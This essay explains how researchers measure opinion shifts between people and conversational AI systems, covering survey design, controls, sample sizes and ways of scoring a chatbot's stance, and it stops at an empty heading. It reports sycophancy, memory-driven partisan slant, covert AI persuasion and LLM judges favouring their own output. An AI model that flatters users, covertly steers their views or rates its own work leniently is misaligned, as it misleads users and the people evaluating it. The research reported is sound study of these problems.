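# How People and Conversational AI Systems Shift Each Other's Stated Opinions

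## What is measured when a person and an AI discuss an opinion

People now discuss contested questions with conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, including whether tariffs help the country, whether parents should track their children by GPS, and whom to elect to the Senate. By the end, the person may give a different answer than at the start, and so may the AI. Researchers want to know how far each side moved, which side caused the movement, and where their opinions would settle if the conversation continued. They borrow many of their methods from older work on influence between people, including opinion-dynamics models, which are mathematical rules for how people's opinions change when they influence one another. Whether these methods still work when one party is an AI depends first on what exactly the researchers are measuring.

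### Stated opinions and stances

A stated opinion is the position a person reports when asked, usually as a number on a scale. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues collected stated opinions in a fairly typical way in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025). Their 266 participants rated their agreement with a proposition, wrote out their reasons and rated their confidence. They then talked with a chatbot or, in the control group, read a fixed statement, and answered again.

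The rating a person gives on a questionnaire may not match what they privately think. Someone might pick 6 because it sounds reasonable, because they have guessed what the researcher hopes to see, or because they had no view until they had to give one. A private belief can also change without the rating changing, since a person who has just defended a 3 for ten minutes may not want to switch to a 5. No questionnaire fully avoids these problems, so these experiments establish a change in stated opinion.

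The corresponding measure for the AI is its stance, meaning the position its output expresses on a question under given instructions and a given conversation history. The chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers train to predict text. An LLM takes in text and produces a continuation. The input includes the user's message and usually a system prompt, which contains instructions that a company or researcher writes beforehand and the user normally does not see. If the system prompt tells the model to argue for lowering the voting age to 16, the chatbot will generally do so. If the instruction is reversed a minute later, the same model will argue against it.

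A chatbot can argue opposite sides of a question when instructed to, so treating its output as evidence of belief would mean crediting it with contradictory beliefs. A student in a debating club can argue an assigned side too, but the student also votes, spends money and talks to friends, which gives us some idea of what the student really thinks. Asking the chatbot for its "real" view only produces more output under slightly different instructions. An LLM may have something that deserves to be called belief, but we can measure its stance without knowing whether it does, and the measurement won't settle the question.

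A model's default stance is the position it tends to take when no one has told it which side to take. Even this default depends on the product built around the model. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, stresses that commercial chatbots come with system-level instructions, tools and personalization that are absent when a programmer queries the model through code. Answers also vary by chance. ChatGPT almost never gives the same answer twice, so one reply is a poor measure of its stance, and an average over several is better.

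### Three ways the output changes

An LLM's output depends on its input and its weights, which are numbers set by training. Two of the three ways an AI's stance can change come from changes to its input, not its weights.

One kind of shift in a model's stated opinions happens within a conversation. Each time the user sends a message, the software feeds the model the earlier messages along with the new one, so the tenth reply continues a text to which the user has contributed ten messages. If those messages explain at length why rents are ruining the user's town, a reply that fits the text will take rents seriously. This shift depends on the text of the conversation, so it disappears when the user opens a new chat with no memory carried over, although the user keeps any change of mind.

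The second way is stored memory, which gets around this reset. ChatGPT summarizes earlier conversations and uses the summaries to tailor later ones, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, the Princeton group tested how this affects political answers. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and sent the same political questions through each user's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then scored the slant of each answer from −3 (leaning most toward the Democrats) to +3 (leaning most toward the Republicans) on a seven-point scale, without being told which memory setting the answer came from.

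Repeated memory-off answers already differ by chance, so the effect of memory is any difference beyond that. Answers with memory on differed from answers with it off by 0.12 standard deviations more than two memory-off answers differed from each other, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. These effects are small and the results preliminary. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized, as only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote made a recommendation. The design may understate the effect of knowing the user, though, because a model can often see the user's full name and rough location even with memory off.

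Retraining is the third way an AI system's stated opinions can change. When a company trains a new version, the weights change, and the default stance can shift for every user at once without any of them having argued for it. A company can also rewrite the system prompt, which looks much the same to users. So even a careful measurement of one version may not describe the next.

It is hard to tell from the outside why a chatbot's responses have changed. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson recalled that the chatbot had previously refused to discuss politics, in a one-line reply. This time it offered to discuss his guiding principles and compare candidates by his criteria. The transcript doesn't show whether the company had retrained the model or changed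 its instructions in the meantime, or whether Johnson had worded his request differently.

### Why the output leans toward the user

Johnson also called ChatGPT "a people pleaser." The technical term for this is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts or arguments warrant. Jiang and colleagues link it to the methods companies use to make models helpful, including reinforcement learning from human feedback.

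In outline, that method starts with people comparing pairs of replies to the same message and picking the one they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score r. They fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Then they adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

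A slight preference for agreement among raters can turn into a strong habit in the model, even though no step in this training aims at flattery. If raters who see two equally good replies pick the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time, agreement adds ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, to the reward. In the standard mathematical form of the method, the ideal end point of training multiplies the odds of one reply against another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds of agreeing by a little over seven, so a model that agreed half the time before this training would agree 88% of the time after it. The 55% and the 0.1 are invented, and real training doesn't land exactly on the ideal end point.

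Rafael Batista, who studies the societal effects of AI at Johns Hopkins, described to NPR what this could do to a voter who already leans one way: "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." Batista was raising a concern, not reporting a finding. A chatbot whose stance moves toward the user's also isn't always being sycophantic. The user may have corrected a wrong figure or made a good argument, and a chatbot that never changed its stance in response would be flawed in a different way.

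### Dividing the gap

The opinion gap is the distance between the person's stated opinion and the AI's stance when both are placed on the same scale. Placing them on the same scale is hard because the person marks a number on a form, while the AI's number may be someone's interpretation of several paragraphs. If the person moves from 2 to 3 on a scale of 0 to 10 and the AI moves from 8 to 6, the gap falls from 6 to 3. The person accounts for one point of that change and the AI for two.

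Someone who looked only at the gap between the two stated opinions might think the AI had persuaded the person a good deal, when most of the narrowing came from the AI's opinion moving toward the person's. Real conversations can be even more one-sided. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, people's opinions barely shifted while the chatbots' output moved substantially.

The general rule is to count each side's movement as positive when it goes toward the other side's starting point and negative when it goes away. This is called directed change, while absolute change ignores direction. The two directed changes add up to the narrowing of the gap. If the person moves from 2 to 1 while the AI moves from 8 to 5, the gap falls from 6 to 4 and the contributions are −1 and +3. In percentages, the AI would be responsible for 150% of the narrowing, which is correct but unhelpful, so points are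 the better unit.

When the two sides pass each other, their contributions no longer add up to the fall in the distance between them. If the person moves from 2 to 6 and the AI from 8 to 5, the contributions are 4 and 3, which add up to 7, but the distance falls by only 5, from 6 to 1. This is because they closed the gap of 6 and then opened a gap of 1 in the other direction. The totals match if the gap keeps its sign, measured as the AI's position minus the person's, since going from +6 to −1 is a fall of 7.

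These measurements show how stated opinions changed, but not why. The person who went from 2 to 3 might have made the same change after thinking about the question alone for ten minutes.

Convergence between a person and an AI means that the gap between their stated opinions narrows, whichever side moves. Convergence between people means that differences narrow among people who have each talked with an AI. The first doesn't imply the second, because the AI's stance can move too. If it stayed fixed, people who all got closer to it would probably get closer to each other. But suppose Ann is at 3 and Ben is at 7, and each talks separately with a chatbot whose default stance is 5. If the chatbot moves to 3 with Ann and to 7 with Ben, it converges with both of them, but they remain 4 points apart.

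| | Ann | Chatbot with Ann | Ben | Chatbot with Ben | Gap in each conversation | Distance between Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Only the people move | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the chatbot moves | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| The chatbot follows while the people harden | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

The gap between each user and their chatbot halves in all three outcomes. Ann and Ben end up closer together in one, as far apart as before in another, and further apart in the last, where each user moves toward an end of the scale and the chatbot's position shifts in the same direction. A researcher who recorded only that gap could not distinguish these outcomes.

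### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Estimates of how many US adults use AI for election information in 2026 range from 8% to 40%. The low figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, conducted from October 12 to 18 and reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). About half of adults use chatbots, but only 8% said they were using them for information related to the 2026 elections. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults, according to the news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of the people using chatbots for election information, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% were checking claims they had seen elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

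The high figure, 40% of all adults, comes from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC), a civic nonprofit, and the Carter Center. The Center for Information Technology Policy cites it next to Pew's 8% and attributes the gap to how the question is asked. Other polls make that plausible. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 people in April, roughly 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. That leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally, though "politics" covers much more than one set of midterms. Asking about plans gives yet another figure. In May, 15% of the registered voters in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) planned to seek political information from chatbots.

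Survey results also depend on which AI products the questions cover. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. A person who reads one about a Senate candidate has received political information from an AI, but may well answer no when asked whether they got any from a chatbot.

Even the choice of answer options can change a survey's result substantially. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in August 2025, 2% of people said they got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. The share who get news this way is 9% if "rarely" is excluded and 25% if it is included. Six months later, Pew Research Center (2026) asked chatbot users to answer yes or no to whether they ever use chatbots to get news, and those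 who said yes made up 13% of adults. Chatbot use was growing over this period, so the drop from 25% to 13% probably doesn't reflect a real decline. More likely, people who would have chosen "rarely" said no when the only other choice was yes.

The 8% and the 40% can both be accurate because they measure different things. The 40% requires a loose definition of use, since only about half of adults use chatbots at all, and 40% of adults would be about four in five of those users. The 8% is the better guide to deliberate use in the weeks before the midterms, but it includes people who only wanted to find their polling place and leaves out anyone who argued with a chatbot about immigration without thinking about the election.

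## Measuring a person's opinion before and after a conversation

The simplest way to find out whether a chatbot changed someone's stated opinion is to have them rate that opinion on a numerical scale before and after the conversation. But the two ratings will often differ even if the chatbot had no effect. Researchers have to separate this ordinary variation from any change the conversation caused, and whether they can do so depends mostly on choices they make before the conversation starts.

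### Wording the question

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers a lot. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) reran a classic experiment in which some people rate their support for spending on "welfare" and others rate spending on "assistance to the poor." On a scale from 0 to 1, support was 0.17 to 0.20 higher for "assistance to the poor." The questions before and after a conversation therefore need the same wording, though that doesn't completely solve the problem. If a chatbot describes welfare as help for poor families for ten minutes, it may change what the person takes the word to mean, and the rating can then rise even though the person thinks the same of every actual program.

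Researchers also have to decide how many questions to ask. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, measured opinions before and after spoken conversations about feminism with a single item, scored from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). They worried that people might become anchored to their first position, so they avoided asking several questions on the topic and added two distractor questions, on social media and climate change. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used three items per issue, each scored from 0 to 100.

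Averaging the answers to several items gives a steadier measurement than using one item. If each answer has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.66 points, the error in the average of three answers has a standard deviation of 0.66/√3, or about 0.38 points. The real gain is smaller because someone in a bad mood may mark all three items low.

### Asking beforehand

A researcher can skip the opinion question before the conversation, randomly assign people to a conversation or a control group, and compare their answers afterwards. Political scientists long preferred this design because people who have just stated an opinion may feel they should stick to it. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston tested this concern in six studies in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*. They found that asking twice introduced little or no bias and made estimates much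 more precise.

Jordan and colleagues then ran a much larger test, with 13,163 US adults and six experiments in each of three samples, and did find a bias. Asking beforehand shrank the estimated effects by 20% on average (95% confidence interval roughly 12% to 29%). It also reduced the standard error, the typical chance error in an estimate, by a median of 49%. That median includes experiments in which each person saw both versions of a question. When each person saw only one, as in most chatbot studies, the reduction was between 31% and 48%. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, the revised version of their paper, still largely recommends asking twice, which seems right for most chatbot experiments.

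The shrinkage may come from people trying to be consistent. It was 54% among participants who could correctly say whether their answer had changed and 2% among the rest. Jordan and colleagues caution that sorting people by something they report after the treatment can produce this pattern by itself. They also varied the amount of other survey material between the two questions, which made almost no difference, so distractor questions probably achieve less than researchers hope.

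Comparing ratings from before and after a conversation is more reliable than asking people whether they changed their minds. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, 30% of answers changed between the first and second question. Half of the people who gave those answers said their view had stayed about the same, and another 11% reported a change in the wrong direction. Jiang and colleagues also asked participants how much their opinion had changed, but they had before-and-after ratings to compare.

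### Random assignment and the follow-up date

People who choose to discuss immigration with a chatbot may already be reconsidering their views on it. Random assignment removes this problem, because the people who have the conversation then differ from those who don't only by chance.

A study can save money by putting every participant through both the conversation and the control condition, in random order, but the first condition may affect answers in the second. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that averaging the two rounds gives the true effect only if this carryover is the same, on average, in both orders. Otherwise the estimate is off by half the difference between the two carryovers. Suppose a conversation raises support by 10 points and 5 of those points remain when the person reaches the control condition, while starting with the control doesn't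 affect later answers. The measured effect is 10 points in the first round and 5 in the second, so the average is 7.5 points instead of the true 10.

Researchers often test for carryover and average the rounds if they find none, but Liu and Zhang show that this test usually has less power than the test for the treatment effect. They advise keeping the design where there is good reason to expect equal carryover. There may be such a reason when comparing two wordings of a question, but there usually isn't when studying persuasion, because a lasting change of opinion is itself carryover.

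The date of the final opinion question should depend on the claim being tested. An answer given a minute after the conversation shows what the person says while the arguments are fresh, but a claim about votes needs an answer much closer to election day. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again after a month and found that about two-fifths of one model's immediate effect remained. The control group has to answer again on the same date, because a month of news can shift opinions in both groups.

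### Choosing the control group

An effect is always a difference from something, and these experiments differ a good deal in what that something is.

| What the control group does | What the comparison rules out | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Answers twice, with no conversation | Random error, being asked twice, outside events | Anything about the chat, including time spent and mood |
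| Chats with an AI about an unrelated topic | Also the novelty, fatigue or pleasure of using a chatbot | Ten minutes of thinking about the issue |
| Records or writes down their own views | Thinking about the issue and putting a view into words | The AI's arguments, or simply having someone or something respond |
| Reads a fixed text with arguments | Exposure to those arguments | The back-and-forth, or extra arguments that came up in it |

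Frantzi and colleagues had their control group make an audio recording of their views. This is a sensible check on whether people change their opinions just by talking about them, but an imperfect one, because the recordings were brief and the conversations averaged over ten minutes.

Comparisons with a fixed text need the most careful interpretation, because the text can persuade people too. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with 200-word messages written by the same models. The conversations moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) more than the messages with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) more with GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points. A study whose only control group read such a message would therefore report an effect of about 3 points for a conversation that moved people by 10. That effect measures what conversation adds to reading, and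 it understates how far the AI moved people.

A researcher who wants to measure the total effect of discussing an issue with an AI, but can include only one control group, should probably have that group chat about an unrelated topic. Two or three control groups are better.

### Why absolute change misleads

Random error in people's answers can look like influence from a conversation. If no one's view changed, but each answer on a scale of 0 to 10 carried a random error with a standard deviation of 0.66, the answers before and after the conversation would still differ by an average of about 0.75 points, counting every movement as positive.

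If a person's opinion T stays the same, their first answer is T + e₁ and their second is T + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are errors. The difference between the answers is e₂ − e₁. Each error has a standard deviation of 0.66, and the variances of independent errors add, so the difference has a variance of 0.66² + 0.66² = 0.871 and a standard deviation of 0.933. For a normal distribution centered on zero, the average distance from zero is √(2/π), or 0.798, times the standard deviation. The average absolute change is therefore 0.798 × 0.933 = 0.745. Positive and negative differences don't cancel in this average because it uses their absolute values.

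Even careful participants can give answers with an error of 0.66 points. In Frantzi and colleagues' control group, first and second answers had a correlation of 0.94, which is very high for a survey question. If answers to such a question have a standard deviation of 2.7 points (an assumed figure), that correlation implies an error of 2.7 × √(1 − 0.94), or 0.66 points.

Absolute change is also a poor measure of real influence. If everyone's opinion truly moved 0.3 points toward the AI, the average absolute change would rise only from 0.745 to 0.783. A conversation that merely tired people and made them answer more carelessly could easily raise it by more.

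Directed change keeps the sign of each movement, so random errors mostly cancel when averaged. With 400 people, the average directed change has a standard error of 0.933/√400, or about 0.05 points, so a true shift of 0.3 points is easy to detect. But the average can hide a split, in which half the participants move toward the AI and half move away. A split would make changes more spread out in the conversation group than in the control group, which a researcher can check, though noisier answers could also cause this.

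### Regression to the mean

Directed change can still mislead when the researcher has the AI argue against whatever the person said first. Some people who answer 10 hold slightly milder views and happened to err upward. They probably won't err upward again, so the group's second average will be lower. If the mean is 5 and the correlation between first and second answers is 0.94, their second answers will average 5 + 0.94 × 5 = 9.7. This 0.3-point drop is regression to the mean, but it looks like persuasion if a chatbot has been arguing for the low end of the scale.

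A control group drifts in the same way, so subtracting its change removes the problem, provided the researcher uses the same rule to decide which direction counts as "toward the AI" for people who never met one. Most researchers go a step further and use regression on the earlier answer. First they flip the scale where necessary, so that a higher number always means closer to the AI's side. Then they fit

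later answer = a + b × earlier answer + τ × conversation + error,

where "conversation" is 1 for people who had one and 0 for the control group. The number b describes how strongly later answers follow earlier ones, including any drift toward the middle. The effect of the conversation is τ, the average difference in later answers between people in the two groups who started from the same answer. Both Hackenburg and colleagues and Frantzi and colleagues adjusted for the earlier answer.

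The regression is also at least as precise as subtracting. If answers are equally spread out before and after the conversation, and the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, adjusting for the earlier answer multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 − r², compared with ignoring that answer. Subtracting it multiplies the variance by 2(1 − r). At r = 0.94 these multipliers are nearly the same, 0.116 and 0.12. At r = 0.4 they are 0.84 and 1.2, so subtracting gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the earlier answer.

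### Ceilings and dropout

Someone who starts at 9 on a scale that ends at 10 and becomes two points more favorable can report only one point of change. Such ceiling effects make an AI that argues for a popular position look less persuasive than one that argues for an unpopular position, even if both are equally persuasive. No formula can recover the unreported change, so the remedy is to choose questions on which few people start near either end of the scale. For this reason, the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues used issues with moderate initial support.

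Dropout can make a chatbot seem to have shifted opinions when no one changed their mind. For example, a conversation group might start with 100 people, half answering 3 and half answering 7, and talk to a chatbot that argues for 10. No one's opinion changes, but 20 of the people at 3 find the chatbot irritating and quit. The average among those who remain is 5.5, compared with 5 in a control group that started with the same answers and lost no one. Adjusting for people's earlier answers fixes this case, because those who stayed answer the same way as before. It won't help if the people who quit are the ones whose opinions would have moved further from the chatbot's position.

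Frantzi and colleagues lost 254 of the 870 people who had passed the first attention check, or 29%. Of those 254, 107 never opened the conversation app and 92 opened it without having a conversation, so technical trouble probably explains much of the loss. A test for differences in dropout between the groups gave p = 0.064, which they read as no evidence of a difference. That is only mildly reassuring, because it is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Hackenburg and colleagues lost 1.7% to 3.5% after assignment but still saw signs of unequal dropout, so they repeated their analyses using each missing person's earlier answer as their final one, and their main results held.

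### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants may guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researcher wants. These experimenter demand effects are an obvious concern when a chatbot has just argued for one side for ten minutes.

Demand effects seem to be small in ordinary survey experiments. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) reran five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. In one version, some participants heard that the researchers expected an increase and others that they expected a decrease. Neither message made the results fit the stated expectation better. Even a 25-cent bonus for answering as predicted had no detectable effect on average, though it did affect answers in some individual experiments.

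One reason was inattention. About a third of the participants who weren't told the hypothesis could pick it from a list, and in the first experiments, telling participants the hypothesis raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points. This small increase weakens the test somewhat, because if an extra 20% of people learn the hypothesis and each shifts their answer by half a point to please the researcher, the average moves by 0.1 points.

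*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) took a similar approach in economic games with around 19,000 participants. The researchers created experimenter demand to push participants' behavior up or down, then used the results as bounds on how participants would behave without it. A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

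This may not carry over to chatbots. Mummolo and Peterson point out that demand effects in laboratories come largely from cues given in person, which online surveys lack. A chatbot may provide some similar cues because it replies, remembers the last message and may seem disappointed. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by telling half the participants that the research team expects the chatbot to persuade people, and the other half that the team expects people to resist.

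In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), the size of the opinion shift depended heavily on the setting. In a survey experiment, 1,406 people had one open conversation with a chatbot, either about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) or about an unrelated topic. The conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations in the assigned direction, ten times the effect of an AI assistant that covertly promoted a position during eight weeks of ordinary use. Demand effects may explain part of the gap, but attention could explain just as much, because the survey made people discuss the issue, while the assistant's users were mostly busy with other things.

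### Checking answers against behavior

Researchers sometimes end a study by asking participants whether they want to donate money or sign a real petition. Moving a slider from 4 to 6 has no consequences for the participant, but a donation costs money and a signature goes on record. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with an AI raised petition signing by as much as 19.7 percentage points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared an AI with professional canvassers by measuring real charitable donations.

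These results make it hard to dismiss AI persuasion as people being polite on questionnaires, but they don't validate the questionnaires. The petition and donation experiments found no evidence of a correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behavior. Providing information drove the changes in attitudes but showed no such role for behavior. People can sign a petition because the chatbot asked politely, without changing their minds about the cause, and they can change their minds without signing anything. A behavioral measure is therefore best treated as a second outcome. If stated opinions change and behavior doesn't, the change did not extend to the action measured, but the participants may still have answered sincerely.

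### How many participants

The number of people an experiment needs depends on the standardized effect, d, which is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of the answers. With n people in each group and answers collected only afterwards, the standard error of that difference is √(2/n) standard deviations. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To get past that line 90% of the time, the true effect has to lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond it. Setting d equal to 3.24 × √(2/n) and solving gives

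n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d², or about 21/d².

A study needs 526 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2. To detect an effect a quarter of that size (0.05), it needs 8,406 per group, about sixteen times as many.

Asking for people's opinions before the conversation multiplies these numbers by 1 − r². If asking also shrinks the effect by 20%, as in the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, we also have to divide the numbers by 0.8², or 0.64.

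| Design | d = 0.2 | d = 0.2, shrunk by 20% | d = 0.05 | d = 0.05, shrunk by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only afterwards | 526 | – | 8,406 | – |
| Ask twice, r = 0.6 | 337 | 526 | 5,380 | 8,406 |
| Ask twice, r = 0.8 | 190 | 296 | 3,027 | 4,729 |
| Ask twice, r = 0.94 | 62 | 96 | 979 | 1,529 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the shrinkage cancels the gain in precision, so asking beforehand helps only when answers are more stable than that. All these sample sizes include only people who finish. With the 29% dropout that Frantzi and colleagues had, getting 526 finishers per group requires recruiting about 740 people for each.

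Small experiments can therefore miss small effects. Jiang and colleagues had 266 participants in three conditions, or about 89 in each if the split was even. If answers before and after the conversation correlate at 0.8, comparing two groups of that size has 90% power only for effects of about 0.29 standard deviations or larger, so a finding that people barely moved does not rule out a smaller effect. The covert persuasion in everyday use had an effect of roughly 0.036 standard deviations. Detecting that with 90% power would require about 16,000 people per group with answers collected only afterwards, or about 5,800 with an earlier answer that correlates at 0.8 and no shrinkage.

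## Measuring an AI system's stance and how it moves

A researcher can ask a chatbot the same question five hundred times, each time in a new conversation, which isn't practical with a human participant. But chatbots normally answer in paragraphs, which have to be converted into numbers before the answers can be compared with a person's rating. Researchers have five main ways of doing this, and the choice can change whether a conversation looks like agreement or disagreement.

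### Asking the model for a rating

The most direct way to measure a model's stance is to survey it. The researcher gives the model a statement and asks it to rate its agreement, for example from 0 (strong disagreement) to 6 (strong agreement). To track the stance during a conversation, the researcher's software sends the transcript so far and the rating question after each round. It sends them as a separate request so that the rating doesn't become part of the text that later replies continue.

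Asking the AI to rate its agreement with a view puts it on the same scale as the person, so the opinion gap is easy to compute. But the user never sees the rating. A model can write three sympathetic paragraphs about a view and still give it a low rating, such as 2.

Another problem is that forced choices are a poor guide to what voters read in a chatbot's answers. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a test by the design studio Convovo, which asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. When the Princeton group asked ChatGPT for voting advice in more ordinary words, it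 almost never recommended anyone. The forced answers are still worth knowing because they show which party's candidates a model picks when it is told not to decline.

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) make this complaint more broadly in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, arguing that a questionnaire records a preference even for a model that would refuse to answer a real user. An older critique, *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, argues that asking dozens of questions in one prompt, rather than each in its own session, can change the answers.

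Models may also lean toward agreeing with whatever statement they get. Researchers can cancel this by using the opposite statement in half the runs and flipping those ratings. Suppose the model's stance is *z* on a scale of 0 to 6 and it always adds *a* points of agreement. It rates the original statement *z* + *a* and the opposite statement 6 − *z* + *a*. Subtracting the second rating from 6 flips it to *z* − *a*, so the two average to *z*.

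### Judging the text

The alternative is to have someone read what the chatbot wrote and assign it a position. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) audited six models before Sweden's 2026 election. It sorted each text into one of six categories: only for the proposal, mostly for, neutral, mostly against, only against, or refusal. It scored the first five from +2 to −2 and averaged the scores. When the proposal was to introduce a third legal gender in Sweden, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts that were only for it, 1 mostly for, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and it refused 3 times. Leaving out the refusals, its stance is (22 + 1 − 17 − 40)/74, or −0.46.

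That average describes none of the individual texts very well, since half were strongly or fairly strongly against and a sixth were in favor. An average near 0 can come from balanced texts or from opposing texts that cancel out, so the share of texts in each category needs reporting too.

Human judges are the natural choice because people read what chatbots write. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations and rate the chatbot. One part of the scale, uncritical agreement, covers whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with the user's points and questioned the user's assumptions. This measures how agreeable the text looks to a reader, but not its position on the issue, because a chatbot can support a socialist and a libertarian equally warmly.

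Most researchers use another LLM as the judge, because people would take years to read as many texts as the 148,302 in the Swedish audit. This works fairly well on clear cases. When Nogueira and colleagues gave 300 conversations to four different judge models, all four agreed on 70% and at least three agreed on 91%. Most disagreements were over whether a reply was neutral or leaned slightly to one side. Grok 4.2 labeled 21% of the replies neutral, while the other judges labeled 10% to 13% neutral.

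Judges can also favor their own output. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6-sol gave its own debates 2.75 out of 3 for how well speakers justified their claims, while two judges from other companies gave them 1.95. A judge may also apply the instructions differently than the researcher intended. *Clash of Languages* (2026) describes replies that listed the arguments a user had requested and then rebutted each one. An OpenAI judge counted these replies as complying with the request because they contained plenty of relevant text, but a Gemini judge did not. The researchers checked 12 disagreements between the two judges by hand and agreed with Gemini in 11.

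The best safeguard is to have people label a sample without seeing the judge's labels, then measure how often the two agree. Some agreement would happen by chance, so researchers usually also report Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found 88% agreement on a sample that the judge had split evenly between two labels. Chance agreement there is 50%, so κ is (0.88 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.76. Bruinsma and colleagues had set aside 540 texts for human coding but hadn't finished that check, so their results depend on a single judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

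### Tracking arguments and word meanings

A researcher can record how the AI responds to each argument instead of judging a whole reply. Either the AI or a judge labels the AI's response to the latest argument as accept, reject or ignore. The AI's recorded position then moves a step toward the other party for each acceptance and a step away for each rejection.

This measures what happens inside the conversation, which a rating can miss. But accepting an argument doesn't mean accepting its conclusion. Someone can agree that rent control helps current tenants and still oppose it. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) therefore has each model report its agreement with the last contribution separately from its position on the original question. *FIGS* (2026) similarly distinguishes acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim.

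A simpler method is to count arguments. If a reply gives P arguments for a proposal and C against, its balance is (P − C)/(P + C), so four for and two against gives 0.33. Dividing by the total adjusts for longer replies containing more arguments. The count captures which arguments a chatbot selects, a subtle way for it to lean, but gives a decisive argument the same weight as a trivial one. A reply that lists five arguments against a policy and rebuts them all would also be scored as strongly opposed to it.

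The Washington Post sorted chatbots' answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions analysis shows*. Grok gave more right-leaning responses than the other chatbots but presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. It therefore counts as right-leaning when compared with the other chatbots, but not when compared with an even split.

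Sentence embeddings avoid categories. An embedding model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, treated as vectors x and y, is the cosine, x·y/(|x||y|), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

Raw cosine similarity between embeddings mostly captures topic. In an embedding with only two numbers, one for topic and one for side, a sentence for rent control might be (10, 1) and one against it (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98, even though they contradict each other. It is better to embed one clear statement for each side and measure where a reply falls along the line between them. Even then, a chatbot that borrows the user's vocabulary can appear to move toward the user's position without changing its own. Embeddings take little compute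 and are good at picking up small shifts in wording, but I would not rely on them alone to measure stance.

### When two instruments disagree

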